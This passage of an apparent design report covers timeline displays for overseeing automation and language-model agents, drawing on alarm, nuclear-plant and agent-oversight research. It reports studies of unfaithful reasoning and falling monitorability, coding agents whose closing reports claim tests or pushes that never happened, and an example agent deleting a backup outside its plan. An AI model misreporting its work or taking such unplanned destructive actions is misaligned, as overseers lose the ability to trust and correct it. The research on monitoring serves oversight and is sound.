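A point suits an instantaneous event, such as an operator's command, and a bar suits an event that lasts. ServiceNow's *Exploring chronological data on the alerts in an alert group* (2026) describes a commercial display that draws each alert as a bar. The bars show technicians the order of the alerts, changes in their severity and whether they have closed. The axis runs from the first alert to the present.

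Bars need a start and an end, and the record may not contain both. The controller in the cooling example reports only when the temperature passes a limit. Drawing a bar between two such reports assumes that the bay stayed warm throughout. If the message reporting the return to normal is lost, the bar will keep growing after the bay has cooled. A builder who has the temperature readings should plot them as a curve, which also shows whether the bay is warming quickly or has levelled off.

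Points pose a different problem because many may fall in the same place. Rockwell Automation's *Event list*, part of the manual for an industrial alarm display, warns that some events may not be visible on the chart because higher-priority events cover them. The list beside the chart gives each event's time, priority and source. An operator who looks only at the chart may therefore miss a minor event just before a major alarm that it might have caused. The display should not let the most urgent event cover others that coincide with it. It can stack them or show how many there are.

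### Zooming, filtering and grouping

When a timeline shows a long record, the marks become too small to read or run together into blobs, as André and colleagues describe. Doctors met this problem early, because a patient's history can contain so much irrelevant data that it hides the relevant findings. *The Visual Display of Temporal Information* (Cousins and Kahn, 1991) defines five operations for timelines of medical data, including slice, filter and overlay.

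All three would help the cooling operator. Slicing would cut out the minutes around the calibration. Filtering would leave only the changes of pump speed. An overlay could start both warm periods at zero, so that a response after 4 seconds appeared beside one after 546 seconds and the operator did not have to compare gaps at opposite ends of the screen.

Filters can mislead users on any display where the absence of an event is meaningful. Plaisant and Shneiderman (2016) note that event data often encode an outcome by the presence or absence of a particular category of event. In the Immich runs, for example, the finding was that test commands were missing. If a user hides test commands and forgets, every run looks untested. The display should therefore keep the names of hidden categories on screen, or show their events in grey, as Agent ATO does.

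Grouping shortens the record without removing anything. In an experiment relevant to how events should be grouped, André and colleagues compared their own timeline, Continuum, with the Simile Timeline, which was then widely used on the web. Both displayed the same data on classical music eras, composers and pieces. Continuum draws composers inside their era and pieces inside their composer. When there are too many pieces to draw, it replaces them with a small histogram of how many fall in each period. Sliders let users choose how much detail to see at each level.

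Sixteen people used both timelines and answered ten questions with each. Each answer earned up to 2 points.

| | Continuum | Simile |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| Average time for all ten questions | 22 min 34 s | 20 min 42 s |

The difference in scores was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. The paper's text gives the gain in accuracy as 20 percent, which doesn't match these averages, because 5.9 points is about 30 percent of the maximum.

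People did much better with Continuum when they had to count, such as how many pieces a composer wrote in a year, or compare, such as which composer of an era was the most prolific. When they only had to find a single event, such as a composer's birth, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two timelines. Three participants would rather have used Google or Wikipedia for such questions. Neither timeline had a search box, because André and colleagues left it out of Continuum to keep the comparison fair.

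The average times are hard to interpret. Some participants gave up on the harder comparisons in Simile, which shortened their times. Others hesitated at first with Continuum because it opened with every composer collapsed into an unlabelled line, and they couldn't tell what they were looking at.

The participants answered questions about past events and weren't responsible for a live system, so the study can't show that a grouped timeline helps an operator notice a fault. It also can't show which of Continuum's features produced the gain, because participants used them all together. The result is still a reason to put counts inside collapsed groups. For example, a collapsed bar for forty agent steps could contain a small histogram of failed tool calls, so the operator can tell which bar to open. The builder should also add a search box and have the display open with a few groups already expanded.

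Continuum's histograms scaled each composer's bars to that composer alone, so users could not directly compare composers' output, and some were confused about what number a bar stood for. Such scaling would be dangerous in an operator's display. Agents shown side by side need a common scale, because otherwise three failed calls by one could look as bad as three hundred by another.

### Timeline, dependency graph or table

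People tend to infer causes from the order of events on a timeline. In the example, the pump speeds up four seconds after the controller returns to AUTO, and a reader would correctly conclude that the change of mode made this possible. But neighbouring events may also be unrelated. If the record contains links between events, the display can draw a line from a cause to its effect. A few such lines are easy to follow, but several hundred would cover the lanes.

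At that point a dependency graph, like the one AgentTrails builds, works better. But it lacks an even time scale, so it has no natural way to show an 18-minute wait. It also has no natural way to show a response that never happened, because there is no result to connect.

A table gives exact values and lets the operator sort, count and search them. In the billing case, the timeline would show that the conversion script finished without an error before the tests began. A dependency graph could show which invoices used the price table after that. To find the prices still in euros, the operator needs a table they can sort by currency. If the three displays share the same event records, selecting the conversion in the timeline can highlight the affected invoices and prices in the other two.

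## Showing why the agent acted and what it will do next

An operator can find the price conversion in a timeline, a dependency graph or a table and still not know why the agent ran it. A display can answer that question with the event that triggered the action, the rule or goal in force, the plan step the agent was carrying out, or the reason the agent gave. Here are the four answers for two actions from the earlier examples:

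| Kind of "why" | Fault manager switches to loop B | Billing agent runs `convert_prices` | Read from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | flow in loop A fell below its limit | a search found prices stored in euros | sensor readings, tool results |
| Rule or goal in force | "if flow is low and pump A is at top speed, switch loops" | the operator's request to stop rounding errors on invoices | rule base, current mode, instructions |
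| Plan step | second step of the switch: start pump B | step 31, "store all prices in cents" | stored procedure, task list |
| Stated reason | none | "A script is the safest way to convert every price at once" | text the agent generated |

Showing only what triggered an action can mislead the operator. If an agent switches loops because a clogged filter has reduced the flow, an operator who sees only the low flow may look for a fault in the pump. For a language-model agent, the latest tool result is likely to look like the trigger, but a sentence in a file the agent read twenty steps earlier may have mattered more.

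The rule behind an action explains why the software responded to a reading, but not whether the reading was accurate. If a sensor is faulty, the display can correctly explain a mistaken action. A goal is even weaker evidence, because the presence of the operator's request in the agent's instructions doesn't establish that a particular action served it.

The plan step shows where an action was meant to fit. Agents abandon plans without reporting it, and the recording software may then file new actions under the last open step. The stated reason is the hardest of the four to check, although it is the easiest to read.

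### The rule that fired

The fault manager's rule might look like this:

```
RULE switch-loops
IF     flow A < 4.0 L/min  and  pump A speed = 100%
THEN   stop pump A;  start pump B;  close valve A1
```

A program called an interpreter compares the current readings with the conditions of every rule and carries out the actions of a rule that matches. It can log the rule's name and the values that matched, such as a flow of 3.6 and a speed of 100 percent. This log entry records the actual cause of the action within the software, because the interpreter chose the action using that rule and those values. An engineer can test the explanation by changing the flow to 4.2, running the interpreter again and confirming that the rule no longer matches.

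A language model has no such rule to log. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the text it has received. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process produces both the stated reason and the tool call. A reason written before the call becomes part of the text and may influence the call, but so may the operator's instructions and every file the agent has read. A reason written after the call cannot have caused it, so the display should at least show which came first.

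Some systems avoid this problem by having the model write a program that ordinary software then runs. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes one that translates questions into Python or Datalog, a logic language, before solving them. The program does produce the answer, but it doesn't show why the model wrote it that way. Young also notes that the method fails for open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into symbols.

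The conventional software that runs a language-model agent does have rules. If a permission check blocked a command or a retry limit ended a loop, the display can name the rule, just as it would for the fault manager.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Young tested whether the reasoning that some models write out before answering mentions what influenced the answer. He gave twelve openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints of six types, such as an answer the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model.

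The source of a display's text may matter as much as the choice of model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer may simply leave out how the model reached it. In either case, a display that shows only the agent's messages to the user will miss most of these acknowledgements.

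The exact percentages are less certain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses produced rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A question with one planted hint is also much simpler than a billing task in which hundreds of lines of code could have influenced the agent.

Other researchers have altered an agent's reasoning to see whether the outcome changes. In one case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent had to accept a premise denying that humans cause climate change, yet its final answer was almost identical to the original (similarity score 0.97), so the reasoning text had served as justification after the fact. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in grid worlds, which are simple maps that an agent crosses step by step. When they transplanted the opening of the reasoning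 from one decision into another, the agent's action followed the transplanted text. Even there, changes in the agent's beliefs about the map did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

The reasoning text sometimes drives the action and sometimes doesn't, and an operator can't tell which from the log. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes two standards. Behavioural faithfulness means the reasoning fits the observed actions, which anyone can check from a trace. Mechanistic faithfulness means the reasoning played its supposed part in producing the action, and establishing that requires an intervention such as Okcu's transplants. A display built from traces can therefore flag reasoning that contradicts an action, but it can't show that consistent reasoning helped produce the action.

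Newer models will not necessarily be easier to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that any misbehaviour is harder to detect by monitoring the model.

### Plans and closing reports in 5,851 sessions

Developers who hand work to a coding agent often come back to a closing report that the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work such reports cover and whether they describe what the agent did or what it had planned. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The collection includes 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9 percent of the sessions come from one product, Claude Code.

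Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's plan, its report and the log of its tool calls from each session. They took the plan from the agent's task list and from statements such as "I'll update the handler", and used its last message as the report. The surrounding software recorded the tool calls without the agent's involvement. A language model extracted the planned actions and the report's claims, and the researchers then sorted these and the tool calls into six types of action, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE.

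Suppose the billing agent planned to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It actually read the code, ran the conversion script, read the price table and edited the code, but never ran the tests. It reported, "I changed the code and ran the tests."

| Record | Sequence of actions |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | READ, EXECUTE, READ, WRITE |
| Report | WRITE, EXECUTE |

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Only the edit has a matching claim, so omission is 3/4. The other two measures use the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the longest series of actions that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence measures how far the log departs from the plan:

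divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan = 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report = (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5

A fourth measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could rebuild. A language model received only the report and listed the actions it implied. Its score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and invented actions. Each measure covers only the sessions that had the necessary records:

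| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

On average, then, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of the omission is due to the reports' length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions must omit at least 55 of them, or 93 percent, even if every claim is true and well chosen. Length also limits recoverability, because a reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else would score only 0.13. These figures show that a report is a poor substitute for the log, but not that agents leave out the wrong things.

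According to the abstract, neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the work. But in the detailed results, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An operator could not identify bad work from a difference this small.

Agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. Divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). A display that coloured every departure from the plan as an error would therefore flag a lot of ordinary work.

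Repair was positive in 38.7 percent of sessions, and it rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when agents abandon it. However, part of this relationship is built into the formulas. When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in order inside the log, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, and repair cannot be positive. At higher divergence, repair can be positive or negative. Their check for the lengths of the three records doesn't remove this effect, so the true size of the drift is uncertain.

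Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked both uses of the language model by hand. The model extracted plans well enough, with an F1 of 0.81 on 50 passages, but it did badly at judging whether the log supported a claim. It marked 67 percent of 99 claims as supported, while the human coder marked 36 percent. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 percent of all claims were unsupported.

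The individual cases are more useful to a display builder than that estimate. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a command that only checks their status. In both cases the agent claimed an outcome without taking the action that would have produced it. Software can look for that action and mark the claim if the action is missing.

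### Setting the plan against the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have a matching action and which actions nobody planned. For the billing run, such a display might look like this:

```
PLAN                               LOG
29  find prices stored in euros    1 search, 3 files read
30  convert prices at checkout     2 files edited, then ABANDONED
                                   edits still in place
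31  store all prices in cents      script finished, no errors
                                   445 prices still in euros
32  run the tests                  tests ran, passed
33  update the documentation       no matching action
--  not in plan                    backup of price table deleted
```

Removing the abandoned branch at step 30 to tidy the plan would hide the cause of the next fault. The agent first changed the checkout code to convert euros to cents, then decided to convert the database instead but left its code edits in place. The checkout would now multiply prices already in cents by 100. The last line needs emphasis because deleting a backup is hard to undo, whereas an unplanned file search would not need it.

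The builder also has to decide which plan to show. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers revise plans with their agents before work begins. The last version the developer agreed to is the natural baseline, and the display should show the agent's later changes as dated revisions rather than overwrite it. Task lists and prose plans need separate labels. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the two agreed poorly (F1 of 0.275) in the 535 sessions that had both. This was because agents tended to write the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, about the next few steps in the code.

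Assumptions are harder to find than abandoned steps because an agent may never state them. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, infer them from what the agent does next. Their software splits a task into separate requirements and, at each step of the trace, answers three yes-or-no questions about each one:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
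- Does the agent's own text support it?
- Does anything returned by a tool support it?

If the billing agent starts the tests, it is treating the conversion as complete. A note in its reasoning that all prices are now in cents would support this, but only from the agent's own text. The script's "finished, no errors" would not count as tool support, since a script can finish without converting every price. Vineis and colleagues call cases supported only by the agent's own text "self grounded" and class them as consistent behaviour. They reserve "ungrounded" for cases with no support at all. An operator's display should mark both as assumptions, because nothing outside the agent has confirmed the conversion in either case.

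Vineis and colleagues checked the software's output against human annotations of 32 traces in which agents answered questions using tools. Under strict scoring, the software's step-by-step reports matched 82 percent of the annotated requirements on average, compared with 6 percent when the same language model filled in the whole report at once. The annotators used the software's own scheme, which probably widened the gap.

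The team also had the model write a plain account directly from each trace, as a builder in a hurry might. Human raters judged 46 percent of these accounts unfaithful to the trace. A second language model, acting as judge, rated the overall quality of 83 percent of the accounts positively, while people did so for only 22 percent. Builders who test their summaries only with an automated judge could miss most of the bad ones.

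### The future half of the timeline

Most timelines end at the present. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display also show which inputs the automated system is likely to receive and how it will respond to them, so that operators can predict what comes next.

For rule-based automation, software can calculate what the automation will do next. *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* (Evans, Etherington and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for airliners that uses the automation's current state and intent to compute the aircraft's horizontal and vertical path for the next five minutes, then draws it for the crew. Without this display, pilots have to combine several hidden conditions in their heads to work out whether and when the automation will change what it is doing. The team evaluated the system with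 pilots in a NASA flight simulator.

The cooling loop needs much less computation. Suppose that at 14:03 bay 2 is at 34.5 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute, and that a rule cuts the bay's power at 40 °C. The time left is

(40 − 34.5) / 0.5 = 11 minutes

If the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 °C a minute, the agent will cut power in roughly 9 to 14 minutes. The display should show that range as a band labeled with the condition, "power off if bay 2 reaches 40 °C", so the operator can see when the agent will act and what would stop it.

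Forecasting is harder when several agents affect each other. Another program might be due to start an instrument in bay 2 at 14:08, which would add heat and make the power cut happen sooner. Neither agent's own forecast would include this. For such cases, Woods proposes What's Next Diagrams, which are meant to track what a group of software agents will do next, given the other events and activities under way. He considers them necessary for keeping up when the tempo of events changes. They combine a display with techniques for computing its contents. Woods lists "local-out" and "regional-around" perspectives, apparently views outward from one agent and across its surroundings, and a field of interest that shifts over time.

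Woods's 2025 slides illustrate the idea with an automation surprise and link to an online demonstration. They cite no paper on the method and report no test with operators. Woods acknowledges that there are "custom examples but no tooling/tools in architectures that scale". A builder can adopt the aim but will have to work out the calculations for each system.

A language-model agent has no rules that a display could run forward to predict its next actions. The display should show the agent's remaining plan steps as intentions, without precise times, because agents in the SWE-chat sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their plan steps, and in the Immich trial ten runs from the same prompt did not all take the same approach. Limits enforced by the surrounding software are a firmer basis for prediction. If the agent cannot write to the live database without approval, the display can show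 that it will have to stop for approval before writing, whatever its plan contains.

### Labelling facts, links and the agent's account

The evidence supports labeling every item with its source and never presenting an agent's statement as a record of what happened.

| Label | Covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | tool calls, readings, query results, rules that fired | 445 prices in euros at 10:42:55 |
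| Inferred | links, groupings and forecasts that software worked out | bay 2 reaches 40 °C in 9 to 14 minutes |
| Agent's account | plans, stated reasons, closing reports | "All prices are now in cents" |

When the agent writes "all prices are now in cents," the fact that it wrote this is recorded, but the claim itself is still the agent's account. If a query later confirms the claim, the display should show the query beside it as a recorded item and keep the claim labeled as the agent's account. An explicit link from a tool call to the result it used is recorded if the software passed an identifier along, and inferred if the link was reconstructed afterwards.

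A summary should carry the label of its least reliable source. If a language model condenses forty recorded steps into one line, that line should be labelled as inferred. If the line also repeats the agent's reason for taking those steps, the reason should keep its own label, written in words such as "the agent's stated reason", because readers can easily overlook a colour or an icon when the sentence itself sounds certain.

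## Watching automation while it runs

Labels that separate recorded facts from an agent's own account help most while the operator can still act. During live monitoring, the operator has to notice that something is abnormal, judge whether the automation is handling it, and decide when to step in.

The clogged filter in coolant loop A shows how little time this can leave. Suppose pump A ran at 60 percent of its top speed at 13:22, when the filter began to clog, and the fault manager then raised the speed by 1 percentage point a minute. At 13:45 the flow is still normal and the pump is at 83 percent. If nothing changes, it will reach top speed in

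(100 − 83) / 1 = 17 minutes

Suppose also that the operator needs 8 minutes to confirm the fault and switch off some equipment so that loop B can carry the remaining heat. They must start by 13:54. An operator who checks the console at 13:30, 13:45 and 14:00 has one good chance to catch the problem, at 13:45. At 13:30 the pump is at 68 percent, which may not look unusual, and at 14:00 only 2 minutes remain. At 13:45, a plot of the past hour would reveal the problem, but a readout of "83 percent" would do so only if the operator remembered the earlier value. The estimate of 17 minutes assumes a steady rate, so the operator would have less time if the filter clogged faster as dirt built up.

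Stepping in can also leave work half done. If the operator stops the billing agent's conversion script halfway, some prices will be in cents and the rest in euros. The script takes only 41 seconds, so an operator who needs a minute to understand the call has to catch it before it starts.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. A presentation from NASA's NESC Academy separates failures to notice that something is wrong from failures to understand what is wrong. People miss changes in front of them and stop checking a system that has always worked. They also understand the system's state less well when the automation has been responding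 in their place.

### Three experiments in nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the closest tests of a live activity display. Licensed operating crews took part in three experiments in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Each experiment compared an ordinary interface with one that showed the automation's activity.

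The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks. An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, such as keeping a pump from starting while its valve is closed. The new displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved. Crews also had dedicated displays for following controllers and automatic programs in detail, and received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

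In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the plant's procedures for a cold start-up by itself, while the crew watched and intervened if something interrupted it. With the ordinary interface, the crew had to work out what was happening from plant readings such as temperatures and pressures. The other interface kept those readings and added two displays of the agent's work, which showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, the actions still to come, and the agent's past and ongoing activities. These displays give similar information to an event-driven timeline, though they may not be laid out like one.

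The review by van de Merwe and colleagues reports the results in enough detail to compare them:

| Measure | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to plant upsets | faster | no clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | better | worse |
| Achievement of the task's goals | better | no difference |
| Perceived workload | lower | no difference |
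| Situation awareness | better in experiment 2 only | no difference |

In the second experiment, operators rated their awareness higher when spoken messages told them which equipment had failed and why. In the first experiment, feedback that covered only what had failed made no difference to awareness.

In the third experiment, crews with the agent displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. The displays may have drawn their eyes away from the plant readings, or a clear account of the agent's progress may have persuaded them that checking was unnecessary. The first problem calls for a different layout, but the second could persist even if the agent's activity and the plant readings were side by side.

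The experiments can't show which display features mattered, because several things changed between the second and the third. The automation did more, the crew did less, and information that had appeared partly beside the components moved to separate displays. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that making automation visible seems to help at the level of components, but that designers shouldn't assume the benefit extends to agents.

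### Alarm floods

A process plant can produce alarms faster than an operator can read them. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) write in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* that these alarm floods remain a significant problem despite efforts to improve alarm systems, and that the usual summary displays do not fully support operators during a plant upset.

One proposed remedy adds a time-based view to the alarm list. *Alarm trend summary display system and method* (Bullemer, Reising and Tolsma, 2012), a Honeywell patent, describes rows of alarm indicators placed beside the ordinary alarm summary to let operators see when alarms occur, in what sequence, how they relate and how urgent they are.

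An invented flood shows why this might help. Each column below is one minute, from 09:00 to 09:09, and each digit is the number of alarms in that minute:

```
FEED PUMP      1.........
FEED FLOW      .1........
HEATER         ....1.....
TANK LEVEL     ..35443544
```

The tank's level is hovering around its limit, so its alarm keeps sounding, and the operator has received 35 messages in ten minutes. If the screen holds only the newest twenty, all of them concern the tank and none is from before 09:05. The feed pump's failure, which started the trouble, has scrolled off the screen, but it is still visible in the timeline's rows as the earliest mark.

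Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial of three alarm-summary designs. How well a design worked depended partly on how operators responded to alarms, and the trial found effective and ineffective strategies with all three. Each design also had features that let operators narrow the detailed alarm list to what they needed.

In the tank example, an operator who answers the newest message first will keep returning to the tank even with the rows on screen, while one who looks for the earliest alarm will go to the pump, and could find it by sorting a plain list. Whoever builds the display therefore also has to teach operators how to use it. When one design beats another in a trial, part of the reason may be that operators used different strategies with the two.

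### How consistent the benefits are

Alarm displays show the state of a plant, while most research on showing the automation itself uses the term "transparency". In this sense, a transparent system lets the operator see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work and found 1,714 records, of which 17 studies met their criteria. Just over half of these studies were military, mostly about drones and support for ground troops.

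The operator's job differed between studies. In six, participants accepted, rejected or chose between an agent's proposals, as when an air traffic controller decides whether to follow advice for keeping two aircraft apart. In five, they supervised the agent and took over when needed. In the other six, they only watched. Van de Merwe and colleagues found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, when participants judged proposals or supervised. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only watch.

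Nine studies measured situation awareness, but only some found an improvement. The results may differ partly because of how awareness was measured. In a study of crewed helicopters working with drones, awareness improved on SAGAT, which tests people with questions about the situation, but not on SART, in which they rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than awareness itself. The second nuclear experiment used SART, so the gain it found may also reflect confidence.

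Workload rose in only two studies. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with added symbols for the agent's motives, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. In the other, the increase seems to have come from the extra text participants had to read. Workload stayed the same or fell in the remaining studies, so there is little support for the concern that every added item burdens the operator.

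Transparency most clearly improved performance when people judged an agent's proposals. In several studies, people given more information about the proposals more often accepted the right ones or rejected the wrong ones. People evaluated plans faster in one study and more slowly in another. There was little evidence that transparency helped people spot threats in the surroundings while they watched an autonomous member of a military squad. This task is closer to live monitoring than judging proposals is, because the operator must keep track of the surroundings as well as the agent.

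Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The nuclear crews were among the few experts, and theirs is the study in which an agent display made problem detection worse.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "more transparent". Eight of the 17 used a model called SAT, which adds information in levels. The first shows the agent's current state and plan, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, reviewed attempts to validate this model. They found that designers had put different contents at the same level, sometimes within a single interface. Task performance matched the model's predictions in only some experiments, and the effects on awareness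 were sparse and weak. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition without the model's information, since comparing level 1 with level 3 can't show whether level 1 is useful.

### History and current reasoning

Most of these studies tested displays of what the agent was thinking or planning at that moment. A display of history can also show that a controller has been in HOLD for eleven minutes, or that it has responded more slowly to each successive rise in temperature. A complete explanation of the controller's latest decision could omit both facts.

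In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested a display of current reasoning by asking 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found effects on awareness and task performance in this setting, but none on workload. The participants' professional experience strengthens the result. But they were asked to interpret the display, whereas an operator on a quiet watch first has to notice that it deserves attention.

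Stating an agent's reasoning adds little when the operator could have guessed it. In one experiment from the 2022 review, a robot reported that it had seen an obstacle and was therefore turning. Adding that it turned to avoid a collision did not improve the operator's awareness. An explanation is more useful when the same action could have several causes. For example, a stopped pump may have failed or been switched off deliberately.

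There is little direct evidence on whether showing past activity helps. In two of the reviewed studies, participants monitored a drone, steered it away from hazards and marked items of interest. Their awareness improved with a display of the drone's previous, present or projected flight path. Like the aircraft's moving map, such a path lets the operator compare a change of course with the route around it. But the review reports the past and projected paths together, so it does not show that the past path alone helped. The third nuclear experiment also displayed past activities next to the actions still to come, and it found no benefit.

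A live history display should show an operator on watch enough of the recent past to recognise a trend, whereas a change history table automatically lists significant changes for someone who has been away. For the operator on watch, an hour of pump speed may be more useful than a complete list of the day's changes.

### Agents that use a computer

Language-model agents that operate websites raise the same problem at a faster pace. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person.

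The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, these strategies did not help people intervene successfully to the same degree.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and the user corrects half of them. The number left uncorrected is

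20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10

Suppose an agent would take 20 problematic actions and the user corrects half of those that occur. If reviewing the plan first prevents 10 of them, 10 × 0.5 = 5 remain uncorrected. A live display that raised the correction rate to 75 percent would also leave 5, since 20 × 0.25 = 5. Only the display makes the user better at catching a bad action in progress, but the results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the reduction from plan review is easier to achieve.

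The interviews and observations suggest that whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that called for their judgement. A "stop" button doesn't help someone who thinks the agent is filling in an ordinary form. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust.

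Fast-changing screens also make agents harder to supervise. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on websites designed to manipulate their users, participants watched a split screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the panels and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Showing the plan and actions together was therefore not enough. The display also needs to connect them, for example by marking the current plan step on the page itself, and keep each action visible after the page changes.

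The participants also had different concerns from the designers of one agent, Operator. It asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but people were frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them. Flagging only purchases would miss these choices. Default settings and hidden terms were also more likely to go unnoticed when the agent didn't ask for the user's input.

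*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that showing traces does not by itself ensure effective oversight, even though products such as GitHub Copilot increasingly show raw actions, tool use and file changes. It proposes that users oversee changes to the terms of delegation as they happen, rather than approve actions one at a time. The billing agent's operator would let it read any file without interruption, but would be notified immediately if it sought access to the live database.

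In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers described four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Real-time monitoring may be hard to sustain. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as the task went on and overlooked details of what the agent produced. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but the pattern is what the automation conundrum would predict.

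Many waits are also too short for a proper inspection. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that existing oversight tools generally assume users have the time and motivation to inspect a run. It uses the term "micro-wait" for a brief, unpredictable period when the user is idle. A display for micro-waits might put one sentence at the top, such as "about to convert 48,655 prices", with the lanes underneath for users who have more time.

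### Attention and clutter

Watching the agent's display takes time away from watching the process. Skraaning and colleagues warn that showing an advanced system's inner workings too thoroughly will almost certainly overload operators. Citing a paper by Skraaning and Jamieson, they describe a 2009 experiment in which visible automation distracted people from their core tasks.

Hiding the automation can be much worse. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where a system called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In two fatal accidents the sensor was faulty. The crews had no way to follow what MCAS was doing, and neither the flight manual nor the transition training covered it. Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failure, but not for its activation. A failure light would have helped only if the aircraft detected the fault, whereas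 a timeline could have marked each time MCAS moved the nose down, even if the fault went undetected.

Yet some automation works well unseen. Skraaning and colleagues mention electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. They leave open which general features of a system should determine whether designers hide or show it. The two cases suggest that builders should consider whether the operator may have to counteract the automation when it is wrong. A driver has a fraction of a second and could do little with a display of wheel braking, whereas the pilots had to recognise what was moving the nose before they could stop it.

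A timeline is most cluttered during a burst of events. Grouping the fault manager's speed commands into one bar reduces the clutter, but the bar should still show when the burst began. Lanes should stay in the same order so that an operator who has learned where bay 2's temperature is does not have to search for it during a fault. The readings should have a fixed place that the agent's messages cannot cover.

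## Returning after an interruption

A tidy display helps operators only while they are looking at it, and they also have to take phone calls and deal with alarms elsewhere while the process continues. A developer who returns to a finished agent run can read the record knowing that nothing more will happen, but the operator who looked up at 14:03 had forty minutes to catch up on while bay 2 was still warming.

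### Change blindness

People often miss even large changes in a scene if something hides the moment of change. Psychologists call this change blindness. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a picture, then a blank screen, then the same picture with one prominent thing changed. Even when the blank is short, finding the difference takes time and effort.

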